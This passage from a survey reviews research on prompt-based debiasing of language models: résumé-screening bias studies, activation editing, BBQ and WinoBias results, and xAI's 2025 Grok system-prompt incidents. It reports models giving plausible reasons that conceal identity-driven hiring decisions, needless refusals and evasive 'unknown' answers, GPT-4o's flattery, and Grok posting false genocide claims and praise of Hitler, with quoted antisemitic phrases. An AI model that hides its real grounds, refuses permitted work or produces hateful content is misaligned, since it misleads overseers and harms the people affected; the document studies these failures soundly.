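A résumé can reveal a candidate's race even when it omits their name. Karvonen and Marks added a line to anonymous résumés saying the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White. They chose colleges of broadly similar standing in the same two cities.

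With Meta's details in the prompt, Gemma-3 12B and Mistral Small 24B each accepted candidates from the historically Black colleges about 7.6 percentage points more often. The gap was two to three points for the two other Gemma models. A college can also signal prestige or academic focus, so this test alone does not prove that the models were responding to race.

Employers may not be able to catch such preferences by reading the model's reasons. Where models had shown a significant gap, Karvonen and Marks searched the reasons for keywords and also had GPT-4o review them. Neither method found any that mentioned race or gender. They then looked at Claude 4 Sonnet with its longer, trained reasoning switched on, at 63 résumés where the decision changed with the candidate's identity. None of the reasoning acknowledged the effect of identity.

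One of those résumés described about 20 years of military and government IT work. Under the name Tamika Williams, the model recommended an interview, with the explanation that the skills would transfer to Meta. Under the name Todd Baker, it recommended rejection, citing the same military background and a lack of modern technology experience. Each explanation is plausible on its own, so the problem is visible only when the two are compared.

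Later work confirms the general finding, but suggests that some models mention demographics more often. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave the same résumés to seven models and asked for reasons before each decision. They looked for influences that the models cited in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. Five models had unstated preferences for women and five for Black candidates, mostly of three to five points. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor unusually often, in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Mentioning race doesn't mean that a model relied on it, though. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes noted a person's background only to call it irrelevant.

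### Editing the model's internal states

As an alternative to instructions, Karvonen and Marks tried to remove the influence of race and gender inside the model. As in activation steering, they took the difference between each open-weight model's average activations for two groups, here in the scenarios from the 2023 study. After scaling, this gave a direction u in the model's internal space that separates, for example, the Black and White versions of a text. While the model read a résumé, they replaced each activation v with

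v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u.

Here ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far the activation lies along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. The edit therefore moves every candidate's activation to the same neutral point along that direction and leaves the rest unchanged. They applied it for race and gender, at every layer and every token.

Averaged over the four instructions, the remaining gaps were typically under 1% and always below 2.5%. This held with Meta's details, with a General Motors prompt that included the top-10% rule, and in the college test. The college result is further evidence that race was involved in that test, because the direction came from scenarios unrelated to those colleges. Some gaps for single instructions were larger. For example, when asked to check hidden assumptions, Gemma-3 12B still accepted women about five percentage points more often than men.

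The edit also had side effects. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, with the largest drop on Gemma-3 12B. On the same model, with Meta's details and the short legal reminder, acceptance rose from 43% to 72% for White candidates and from 56% to 73% for Black candidates. The gap nearly closed, but because acceptance rose for both groups, an employer with a fixed number of interviews would have to deal with the extra accepted candidates.

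These results show that the models' internal signals of race and gender affected decisions despite instructions to disregard both, though a different instruction might have prevented this. The edit requires access to a model's activations, so Karvonen and Marks could not try it on Claude, GPT-4o or Gemini.

### Whether better wording would have worked

Karvonen and Marks did not report results without an anti-bias instruction, so their figures show how much bias remained but not how much the instructions removed. Mistral's 12-point gap might have been 20 points without them, or eight. A reminder about discrimination could conceivably widen the gap by making the model less likely to reject Black or female candidates. If so, also telling the model not to favour disadvantaged groups should have helped, but two of the four instructions did that and large gaps remained under both.

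The wording of the instruction mattered. With the legal warning adapted from the 2023 study, Mistral's race gap was 4.1 points, compared with 13 to 15 under the other three instructions. But the same warning left Gemini with a gap of 10.8 points, twice its gap under the request to check for hidden assumptions. No instruction stands out as best overall, since each of the four produced the smallest race gap on at least one of the seven models. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because each rate is based on only about 220 to 240 decisions. An instruction that worked well against racial bias also didn't always work well against gender bias. The short legal reminder reduced GPT-4o's race gap to 1.3 points but left a gender gap of 7.9.

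An employer could reasonably test several instructions on its own model and job advertisement and keep the best one. But that instruction might no longer be the best if the advertisement changed, given how much a page about company culture altered the results.

Karvonen and Marks left some promising instructions out of their realistic tests. They did not tell models to imagine that personal characteristics had been removed, which had been one of the two best instructions in 2023. They asked models to reason about the candidate, but not to think about how to avoid bias before deciding.

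Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested an instruction similar to the imagined removal. They rewrote 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format and paired each with 12 male and 12 female names. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the candidates from 1 to 10. Candidates with female names scored 0.162 points higher on average. The team then told the models, in Japanese, to ignore name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. The gap was still 0.137 points, and the small reduction could be due to chance. The team tested only one wording, but an employer would want a model to do almost exactly what it described.

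An instruction not to discriminate may fail because it leaves the candidate's name in the prompt. When Hoffstedde and colleagues replaced the name with a placeholder, the gap between the male and female versions almost disappeared, because the two versions were now identical and only random variation could separate them. This also changes the prompt, but it removes information instead of asking the model to ignore it.

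Removing names also causes problems. GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder, an unexpected case of over-refusal. And a résumé without a name may still list Howard University, which can suggest the applicant's race. An employer can delete such details too, but each one could be relevant to the job.

### Newer models and other hiring tasks

Some newer models show little bias even without an instruction. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on about 6,000 real job postings, comparing 24,024 pairs of profiles with distinctively Black and White names for each model. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points. Every later model either had no clear gap or favoured Black names, by at most 3.01 points. Most later models also favoured women, and the largest gap was 5.80 points, for Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4-mini, released in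 March 2026, had no clear gap on race or gender.

These gaps are much smaller than those with Meta's details, even though the prompts named real companies, so a company name alone may not be enough to produce a large gap. Gao and colleagues gave the models a job title, a location and a short profile, but no culture description or rule about the top 10%. Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash also looked almost unbiased in a short prompt in 2025, so GPT-5.4-mini's encouraging result does not establish how it would behave in a longer prompt. Newer models also differ from one another, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one of the two strongest preferences for female names in the Japanese study.

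The direction of bias can also depend on what the employer asks for. Keita and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés in male and female versions. The estimates were 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions. Besides changing names and pronouns, the researchers had added typically gendered descriptions, such as "empathetic" for women and "decisive" for men. In a smaller test with identical descriptions, male names, titles and pronouns still raised the estimates from three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but from only one of four acting as a senior expert.

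An employer who tests only interview decisions could miss such a difference in pay. If the employer then told the model to stop favouring women, the interview gap might shrink while the salary gap grew.

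## Debiasing prompts on stereotype questions

Many stereotype tests, unlike tests with matched job applications, use questions with right answers, so researchers can also check whether a debiasing prompt makes the model less accurate.

### The BBQ test and its bias score

Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *BBQ*, published 58,492 multiple-choice questions about nine kinds of stereotype, including those about age, religion and disability, and two combinations of them. BBQ stands for Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. Each question comes in two versions, as in this invented item about age:

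- Ambiguous version: "A 71-year-old and a 24-year-old signed up for the bicycle shop's repair class. Who struggled with the booking app?"
- Full version: the same text, with a sentence added before the question: "The 24-year-old gave up on the app and phoned the shop, while the 71-year-old booked in a minute."

The possible answers are the 71-year-old, the 24-year-old and "unknown" (or an equivalent phrase). The correct answer is "unknown" in the ambiguous version and the 24-year-old in the full one. A model that picks the 71-year-old in the ambiguous version is probably relying on a stereotype. If it also picks the 71-year-old in the full version, the stereotype may have overridden the facts.

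Each item also has an opposite question ("Who found the app easy?") and a copy in which the two people swap places. These variants help distinguish stereotyping from a habit of picking the older person whatever the question. Because of them, the facts in the full versions contradict the stereotype about as often as they support it.

The bias score starts from the answers that name a person:

s = 2 × (stereotyped answers / answers that name a person) − 1.

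The bias score s is 0 when half of the answers other than "unknown" fit the stereotype, +1 when all of them do and −1 when none do. For ambiguous questions, researchers multiply s by the share of wrong answers, 1 − accuracy, so that a model gets credit for saying "unknown". *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) uses a simpler formula, which subtracts the number of counter-stereotyped answers from the number of stereotyped answers and divides the result by the number of ambiguous questions. The two formulas give the same result if s is calculated from only the ambiguous questions.

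### How more "unknown" answers can look like less bias

Suppose a model answers 100 ambiguous questions and 100 with full context. A debiasing line is then added to the prompt, and its only effect is to make the model answer "unknown" in three quarters of the cases where it had named a person, for both kinds of question. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Questions and answers | Without the line | With the line |
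|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous: "unknown" (right) | 60 | 90 |
| Ambiguous: stereotyped person | 28 | 7 |
| Ambiguous: other person | 12 | 3 |
| Full: right person | 88 | 22 |
| Full: wrong person | 8 | 2 |
| Full: "unknown" (wrong) | 4 | 76 |

The bias score on ambiguous questions falls from (28 − 12)/100 = 16% to (7 − 3)/100 = 4%, and accuracy on them rises from 60% to 90%. But when the model does guess, it still picks the stereotyped person 70% of the time. It also now gets only 22 of the full questions right. The bias score for full questions does not reflect this loss because it leaves out "unknown" answers, so the line would look very effective to someone who checked only the bias scores.

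*DeFrame* (2026) counts a refusal on BBQ as "unknown", so a prompt that causes over-refusal would also raise accuracy on ambiguous questions. The scoring is still reasonable, since a refusal doesn't stereotype anyone.

### Three debiasing prompts on BBQ

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in real models. They compared three prompts with a plain question. In the first, they told the model to answer again and remove bias from its answer. In the second, they ended the question with "The answer that does not contain bias about age is", replacing "age" with the relevant category, and left the model to complete the sentence. In the third, they asked for an unbiased answer and had the model think about how to avoid stereotypes before choosing.

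| Model | Prompt | Bias score, ambiguous | Right, ambiguous | Right, full | "Unknown", full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Plain question | 1.22% | 44.88% | 43.96% | 31.21% |
| | Answer again | 2.92% | 34.47% | 55.07% | 16.80% |
| | Unbiased ending | 0.68% | 57.73% | 33.25% | 42.35% |
| | Think first | 0.68% | 62.00% | 32.71% | 43.34% |
| Mistral-7B | Plain question | 3.00% | 35.85% | 77.30% | 13.40% |
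| | Answer again | 3.31% | 42.01% | 67.73% | 17.95% |
| | Unbiased ending | 0.15% | 90.04% | 17.12% | 77.08% |
| | Think first | 0.72% | 85.27% | 37.12% | 54.32% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Plain question | 0.46% | 78.62% | 89.13% | 7.08% |
| | Answer again | 0.75% | 87.44% | 64.70% | 30.94% |
| | Unbiased ending | 0.27% | 93.24% | 52.65% | 44.49% |
| | Think first | 0.03% | 97.96% | 71.45% | 26.83% |

The unbiased ending and the request to think first lowered both the bias score and accuracy on full questions on all three models. The effects reversed when Llama-2 had to answer again. It answered "unknown" less often, got more full questions right and had a higher bias score. In each case, the prompt mainly changed how readily the model named anyone.

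Reasoning before answering did not clearly make the remaining guesses less stereotyped. When GPT-3.5 named a person in response to an ambiguous question, its choice matched the stereotype 60% of the time with the plain question and 64% of the time when it reasoned before answering. For Mistral, the share fell from 60% to 52%.

The bias scores also look small partly because of how Yang and colleagues calculated them. They took s from the full questions, where the facts usually settle the answer. On ambiguous questions, 38.20% of Mistral's answers were stereotyped and 25.95% were counter-stereotyped. Simply subtracting the second figure from the first gives a score of about 12%, not 3%.

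When the "unknown" option was removed, Mistral got 87.83% of full questions right with the plain question but only 66.40% with the unbiased ending, so the ending also made it worse at choosing between the two people. On ambiguous questions, its choices became almost balanced, at 47% stereotyped and 46% counter-stereotyped, compared with 57% and 42% before. This could be a real reduction in stereotyping, but the lower accuracy on full questions suggests that Mistral was partly choosing more at random.

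Another experiment may explain why the models answered "unknown". Yang and colleagues showed each model a question with an answer and asked whether the answer contained bias. For questions about physical appearance, GPT-3.5 labeled 89% of the stereotyped guesses as biased, but also 79% of the correct answers that the text supported. For Llama-2, the figures were 99% and 97%. If a model labels almost any answer about a group as biased, "unknown" is nearly the only answer it can give when instructed to avoid bias.

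The team also tested whether answers stayed the same when they randomly switched off parts of the network, over 30 runs. When told to think first, the model gave inconsistent answers on both ambiguous and full questions. A model in normal use does not run with parts missing, so this is weaker evidence against the prompts than the lost accuracy.

Three newer models also answered "unknown" more often on questions adapted from another set, CrowS-Pairs. Mistral-Small-24B did so 90% of the time, up from 50%, when told to treat groups equally and to choose "unknown" if information was insufficient. None of these questions contained enough information, so "unknown" was the right answer. Yang and colleagues interpret the increase as more evasion, but the model may simply have been following a clear instruction.

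### Prompts that make a model revise its answer

In an earlier study, *Thinking Fair and Slow*, Furniturewala, Jandial and colleagues (2024) were more optimistic about prompts with several steps. They tested four models on StereoSet, where a sentence can end with a stereotyped word, a counter-stereotyped word or a meaningless one. The main score is how often the model rates the stereotyped word as more likely than the counter-stereotyped one, and 50% is ideal.

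A plain statement that the text was unbiased made the score slightly worse on all four models. On Llama-2, for example, it rose from 64.78% to 66.85%. Self-refinement, which showed the model its first answer and asked for an unbiased one, worked better. The team also tried implication prompts, where the model first wrote what its answer implied about the group and then revised the answer. The best implication prompt for each model moved the score 27% to 39% of the way to the ideal. On Mistral, the score fell from 63.69% to 58.48%. The models still preferred sensible words to meaningless ones about as often as before.

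A second round of self-refinement added almost nothing. The gains also depended on the measure. When the models wrote sentences about different groups, implication prompts narrowed the gap in how favourably three of the models described the groups, but widened it for Llama-2, from 0.08 to between 0.13 and 0.16.

The usual form of StereoSet has no "unknown" option, so a model cannot improve its score by evading the question. It also does not test factual accuracy, so it cannot show the kind of loss that Yang and colleagues found. Furniturewala and colleagues tested truthfulness and reading separately and found that performance held up reasonably well.

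### Stereotypes that carry over from the pretrained model

A prompt might work better if a model's stereotypes depended mainly on how the task was phrased. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested this on four models with WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences about pairs of occupations. In an invented example, "The mechanic phoned the librarian because she was running late," the model has to decide who "she" is. For each of 40 occupations, the team measured how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was male than when it was female, then averaged the sizes of these differences to get the model's overall bias.

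They measured bias both when the model only continued a text and when it answered a multiple-choice question. The biases for individual occupations correlated at 0.94 or more between the two settings, so a model linked nearly the same occupations most strongly with men in both. Two base models showed the same pattern. Instruction tuning reduced the average bias of Mistral 7B from 40.87% to 34.06%, but the biases before and after tuning correlated at 0.99.

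A correlation doesn't measure the size of the bias, though. If a prompt halved the bias for every occupation, the correlation would still be 1. Few-shot prompts did reduce the bias. With 100 counter-stereotypical examples, chosen to include more of the occupations on which Llama 3 8B was most biased, the model's average bias fell from 27.79% to 15.13%, while the correlation stayed at 0.91.

The team then compared several debiasing prompts. One had the model answer again without bias. Another, based on earlier work on causal reasoning, first asked the question with neutral placeholders, then with the original words. They also tried stating the reverse of a stereotype, for example that most nurses are men.

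| Model | Average bias, no debiasing prompt | Answer again | Placeholders first | Reversed stereotype ("most") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27.79% | 29.59% | 5.67% | 9.33% |
| Llama 3 70B | 9.88% | 10.62% | 5.98% | 18.12% |
| Falcon 40B | 28.23% | 29.58% | 17.98% | 12.27% |

Placeholders lowered the bias on all three of these models. They probably helped on Mistral 7B too, where the bias was 16.39% with placeholders and 27.16% when the model answered again. This is one of the best results for a debiasing prompt, and it fits the finding from hiring that removing a name works better than asking a model to ignore it.

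Even so, Sivakumar and colleagues concluded that no strategy worked consistently, partly because they also judged success by the correlation. With placeholders, the correlation fell to 0.69 on Llama 3 8B but stayed at 0.88 or above on the other models. The size of the bias probably matters more than the correlation to a person whom a model might stereotype.

Other results support their conclusion more strongly. Falcon's accuracy on sentences with only one correct reading dropped from 92.82% to 77.05% with placeholders. On a smaller version of BBQ, the placeholder prompt lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy in all six categories tested. For physical appearance, accuracy fell from 76.51% to 59.39%. The prompt left the correlation for age almost unchanged.

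The effect of the reversed stereotypes came from their content, since neutral statements such as "all people are alive" left the bias about the same. But on Llama 3 70B, which had little bias to begin with, the reversed stereotypes overcorrected and nearly doubled the bias, which was now mostly in the opposite direction. Because the prompt works by giving the model false information, it might also affect answers to other questions.

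Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that models with better reasoning respond better to debiasing prompts. The placeholder prompt weakened the correlation more on Llama 3 8B than on Mistral or Falcon, which scored lower on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. However, Llama 3 70B had the highest score, and its correlation fell only from 0.94 to 0.88. Four models are too few to show whether the suggestion is right. The larger Llama model did show much less bias without any debiasing prompt.

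Telling a model to reason doesn't ensure that it reasons well. The paper says step-by-step reasoning made Llama 3 8B fairer overall, but its table shows average bias rising from 27.79% to 34.41%.

### Invented people

Stereotypes can also appear when a model isn't answering a question. In *When LLMs Imagine People*, Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) had 12 models from OpenAI and Mistral each invent 10,000 people, specifying each person's name, gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, social class, education, occupation and main interest. They then measured how strongly the traits were associated in the 16 pairs that combine one of the first four with one of the last four.

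Their measure is based on Cramér's V, which compares the actual number of people in each combination with the number expected if the traits were unrelated:

V = √(χ² / (n × min(k − 1, r − 1))).

χ² measures the total departure from the expected numbers, n is the number of people, and k and r are the numbers of categories for the two traits. V is 0 if gender and occupation are not associated, and 1 if the association is as strong as possible. The team rescaled V to make different traits comparable and treated rescaled values above 1 as very high. GPT-4o had the lowest average, 0.678, and the newer GPT-5 had 0.950.

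They then added an instruction to represent people of different genders, ages, backgrounds and regions, ending with "Avoid stereotypes and keep descriptions neutral and inclusive". They apparently tested it on the six newest models. None of the 16 associations fell significantly, with p-values from 0.255 to 0.988. If they tested only for reductions, as the description suggests, the 14 p-values above 0.5 would mean that most associations became slightly stronger on average.

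With only six models, the test could have missed a modest improvement. The original prompt already asked for "diverse" people, so the instruction may have added little. Most of the instruction was also about variety, whereas V measures how strongly traits are associated. A model could invent equal numbers of men and women in a wide range of jobs and still make every nurse a woman. An instruction to assign occupations independently of gender would match the measure better, but Cao and colleagues did not test one.

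### One kind of prompt on three tests

Studies of debiasing prompts use different models, wording and tests, so it is hard to tell why their results disagree. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this easier by applying the same method, an instruction placed before the question, to the same models on several tests. For Llama-3.1-8B, the instruction appeared to worsen gender bias on one test and reduce it on another. The model's preference for stereotyped words on StereoSet rose from 77.34% to 81.89%, while on WinoBias, where it had to fill in a pronoun, the gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped choices narrowed from 25.26 to 16.16 points.

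Bias scores vary with the form of the question, even within BBQ. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) reports age bias scores from 0.112 to 0.320 for one small model across 22 prompt combinations.

The instruction worked fairly well on BBQ. Averaged over gender, nationality and religion, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 54.50% to 75.13%, while its accuracy on full questions fell only from 91.18% to 86.08%. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B gained 23.86 points on ambiguous questions and lost 15.58 on full ones. Lin and colleagues also changed activations inside the larger model, which raised accuracy on ambiguous questions by nearly as much as the instruction did and lowered accuracy on full questions by 2.23 points.

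Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often users ask questions that the available text cannot answer. If q is the share of such questions, the instruction makes Llama-3.1-8B more accurate overall when 20.63q > 5.10(1 − q), or when q is above about 20%. The threshold is about 40% for Llama-3.2-3B and about 53% for Mistral-7B with the unbiased ending that Yang and colleagues tested.

These thresholds treat all errors as equally bad. An operator who thinks a stereotyped guess is worse than an unnecessary "unknown" would accept a lower threshold. But BBQ's questions are half ambiguous and half full, while most customers who write to a bicycle shop about an order expect its records to contain the answer.

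## Changes to Grok's system prompt in 2025

A badly chosen debiasing prompt can lower a model's accuracy on a stereotype test. A bad prompt may do more harm when a chatbot answers in public, as Grok does. Elon Musk's company xAI develops Grok and owns X, the social network where the chatbot replies to people's posts. In May 2025, after a change to its system prompt, Grok began to bring up a false story of genocide in unrelated conversations. In July, after further changes, it praised Adolf Hitler.

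X users call on Grok by typing "@grok" in a post, so its prompt contains other people's posts as well as xAI's instructions. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) also describes an earlier change to those instructions. In February, an xAI employee told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, and xAI withdrew the line when users pointed it out. That instruction left material out of a few answers, which was much harder to notice than the material the May instruction added.

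### South Africa in answers about baseball

An xAI employee changed the reply bot's prompt without authorisation, according to Newsday (2025). xAI said the change was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The company said only that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", in a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*.

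The episode lasted a few hours, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). During that time Grok answered questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks on "white genocide" in South Africa. There is no evidence that the country has sponsored or organised killings of white farmers. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who asked Grok to confirm the salary of the baseball player Max Scherzer. The reply never mentioned baseball. It called the genocide claim "highly debated" and gave some of the arguments for it, but also cited a South African court ruling that called it "imagined". The new text changed what Grok talked about more than what it concluded, so it fell short if the employee wanted Grok to endorse the claim.

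xAI's statement did not include the wording of the instruction, so it is unclear whether its effect spread beyond its intended scope. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* quotes part of an instruction that ends "even if the query is unrelated". If the employee wrote that, Grok was following the prompt, and the mistake was in the instruction's scope. If the employee only told Grok how to answer questions about South Africa, the topic spread to other conversations without an instruction to raise it there. That is plausible, since an emphatic passage about South Africa could make the subject more likely in every reply. In either case, testing the new prompt only on questions about South Africa would have missed the problem. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the episode as a case where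 a system prompt inadvertently encouraged bad behaviour.

In mid-May Grok also wrote that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The article that quotes the fragment says xAI blamed the same unauthorised change, but The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not said whether the two were connected. If they were, a passage about South Africa also affected how Grok treated evidence on another subject.

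xAI promised constant monitoring and a review process to stop employees from changing the prompt on their own. It also began to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Few large developers did this. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), Google DeepMind and OpenAI disclosed nothing about the system prompts of their most advanced systems.

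### New instructions in July

In June, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it wrote that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence since 2016. On 4 July he announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly".

xAI changed the instructions for Grok's replies on X at least five times between 6 and 15 July. The table draws on a repost of The Verge's report *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*, on xAI's own statement, which *Groks instructies* reproduces, and on the published prompts that Neumann, Pi and Singh excerpt in *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026). Times are Pacific.

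| Date | Change to the instructions | In the published prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July, 4:01 p.m. | Added: an instruction to treat "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media" as biased, and one not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated | Yes |
| 7 July, about 11 p.m. | Added through a code update: a set of older instructions on bluntness, tone and style | No |
| 8 or 9 July | Removed: the line on politically incorrect claims | Yes |
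| 12 July | Added: "Your response can be politically incorrect", again if well substantiated | Yes |
| 15 July | Added: "Responses must stem from your independent analysis"; removed: lines on dry humour and vulgarity | Yes |

The text from 6 July strengthened an existing instruction. The May prompt had told Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*. The July text told Grok to assume that opinions from the media were biased.

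The worst posts appeared on Tuesday 8 July. A troll account named Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in Texas floods "future fascists". Grok wrongly identified a woman in a screenshot as Steinberg and wrote of her surname, "Every damn time", a phrase from an antisemitic meme. When a user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with "this problem", Grok named Hitler, and it told another user that camps would be effective. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. CBS News reported that Grok sometimes wrote that it had misidentified the woman, then made more antisemitic comments about Steinberg in the same conversation.

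xAI switched off Grok's replies on X at about 3:13 that afternoon, some 16 hours after the code update. People could still use the chatbot in private, according to KEYT, and xAI said the update had affected none of its other services. This supports the view that the added instructions mattered, since the other services also ran on xAI's models. But a private chat does not usually begin with a thread of hostile posts either.

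### Which words were responsible

Early reports pointed to the line about politically incorrect claims. *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), an NPR story published by Michigan Public, said that Grok's behaviour appeared to stem from the weekend's update and specifically mentioned that line.

xAI gave a different explanation a few days later. The company said that the code update had unintentionally added outdated instructions to the prompt. Its staff ran ablations, which are tests that remove parts of a system to see which of them matter, and blamed three passages:

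- "You tell it like it is", with the addition that Grok did not mind offending politically correct people
- an instruction to work out a post's "tone, context and language" and match them in the reply
- an instruction to write "just like a human" and be engaging, without repeating what the post already said.

None of these lines mentions Jews, Hitler or any political position, and the last two are only about style. According to xAI, they led Grok to prioritize engaging replies over its core values and to reinforce any leanings users had already shown in the thread, including hate speech. Tone and content are hard to separate in such a thread. If a bicycle shop told its chatbot to match each customer's tone, a customer who ranted about immigrant mechanics might get a blunt reply that also partly agreed with the rant.

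The outdated instructions also told Grok to stick to "truth-seeking and neutrality", but this did not prevent the posts. A general value gives a model much less guidance on what to write next than the specific words and opinions in the thread it is continuing.

The timing partly supports xAI's account. The published line on political incorrectness had been in the prompt for about 31 hours before the code update, and Grok praised Hitler after the update. xAI also put a similar line back within days. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces the system prompt of Grok 4, the next version of the model, and that prompt contains the original line almost word for word. xAI evidently did not think the line was the main problem. The line could still have contributed on 8 July, when the prompt contained both sets of instructions for much of the day.

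Neither change explains what Grok wrote the weekend before. Fast Company's *Inside Elon Musk's Grok* (2025) describes a reply from Saturday about "anti-white stereotypes" and "forced diversity" in Hollywood. When another user asked which group was responsible, Grok pointed to "Jewish executives". The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* notes that the technology site Gizmodo reported the exchange on Sunday, more than a day before the code update. The improvement Musk announced on Friday may have included other changes to the prompt or the model, or the users' leading questions may have been enough to produce these replies.

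Outsiders could not check much of this because xAI's published prompts did not show everything that Grok received. In July 2025 the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the line about telling it like it is did not appear in the history of those prompts. He recommended that xAI update the public copy automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt.

### How strong the evidence is

xAI's ablations are the most direct evidence on the cause, but the company's statement gave no figures. It did not say how many threads the staff tested, how often Grok produced hateful replies with all the instructions in place, or how far removing each line reduced them. The three lines might have been harmful only in combination. xAI also had a reason to prefer an explanation based on old code, which sounds less damaging than a fault in the model or in a deliberate instruction.

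xAI said that the cause was independent of the underlying language model, but Musk blamed the model. On 12 July, he wrote that it was hard to avoid both "woke" answers and "mechahitler", and that hours of work on the system prompt had not solved the problem because there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (Maginative, *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, 2025). Both explanations can be partly right, since the same three lines might have made a model with different training merely rude.

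Users' prompts also contributed to Grok's behavior. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust, and Musk said it had been "too compliant to user prompts". *@GrokSet* (2026), a study of conversations with Grok on X, includes a milder example in which Grok matched the tone of a user who swore at it, giving a correct scientific explanation full of swear words. But user prompts don't explain everything, because Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some of the Nazi references in July came without any prompting.

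The New York Times came closest to an independent test of the prompts' effect. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through its programming interface (API), using system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when given the 16 May prompt, but named the left when given the 6 July prompt. A version for businesses, without xAI's editorial instructions, gave much more neutral answers, which suggests that the prompts caused much of the slant.

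By 11 July, more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times's findings, reported in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The Times compared whole prompts that differed in several lines, so we can't tell from its results which sentence moved which answer. It asked survey questions rather than placing Grok in hostile threads, so its test is weak evidence about what caused the antisemitic posts. The later sections on personas and rewriting cover more controlled measurements of political shifts and side effects.

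### Repairs and later changes

After the July incident, xAI deleted the outdated instructions and the code that had added them. It simulated the threads that had triggered the posts to check that the problem was gone, and added monitoring and checks before release. Simulating whole threads was sensible because a test on isolated questions could not show how Grok would respond to an instruction to reflect a thread's tone.

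Grok 4 soon had problems that did not come from a direct instruction. xAI said on 15 July, in a statement that Willison quotes, that when users asked for its surname, the model searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked what it thought, it searched for the views of Musk or xAI. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* notes that the system prompt did not tell it to consider Musk's opinions. xAI responded by adding the line to the prompt that required "independent analysis".

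OpenAI had also used a system prompt to correct its model GPT-4o, which became excessively flattering after an update in April 2025. Ezell and colleagues report that OpenAI suspected a combination of training changes had caused the problem, while Neumann and colleagues note that the company updated the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. A prompt can therefore help fix a problem it did not cause, so a successful fix is weak evidence about the cause.

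A later shift in Grok's answers may have come from a change to its system prompt, though xAI published no explanation. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scores how far Grok 4 validated ethnonationalist pseudo-science. On Grok's website in October 2025, the scores ranged from 10 to 92 and averaged 33.2. Two weeks later they ranged from 70 to 75 and averaged 71.0. The average through the API was 24.8 both times, so a researcher who used only the API would have noticed no change. On 7 November, Musk shared a post that cited sources inside xAI about an update to Grok's system prompts.

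## Persona descriptions and how far they move a model

Studies of personas usually change a single description, unlike the New York Times's comparison of Grok's system prompts. Researchers ask a model the same questions with and without the persona. The answers are usually closed, such as "yes" or "strongly disagree", so researchers can score tens of thousands of them and quantify how much the model's answers change.

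### Principles in the system prompt

Miehling and colleagues define steerability as movement from a baseline and built a benchmark on that definition. The benchmark uses short statements that express a trait or its opposite. For example, "It is important to be kind" counts towards agreeableness, and "I am cold and aloof" counts against it. The benchmark covers 32 traits, including openness, narcissism, risk-seeking and political liberalism.

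The team put one or more of these statements in the system prompt, after the words "You abide by the following principles". In the user prompt, they gave a different statement about the same trait and asked whether the model would say it. They then compared the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no". Some questions used statements for the trait and others used statements against it, so a model could not score highly by always saying yes.

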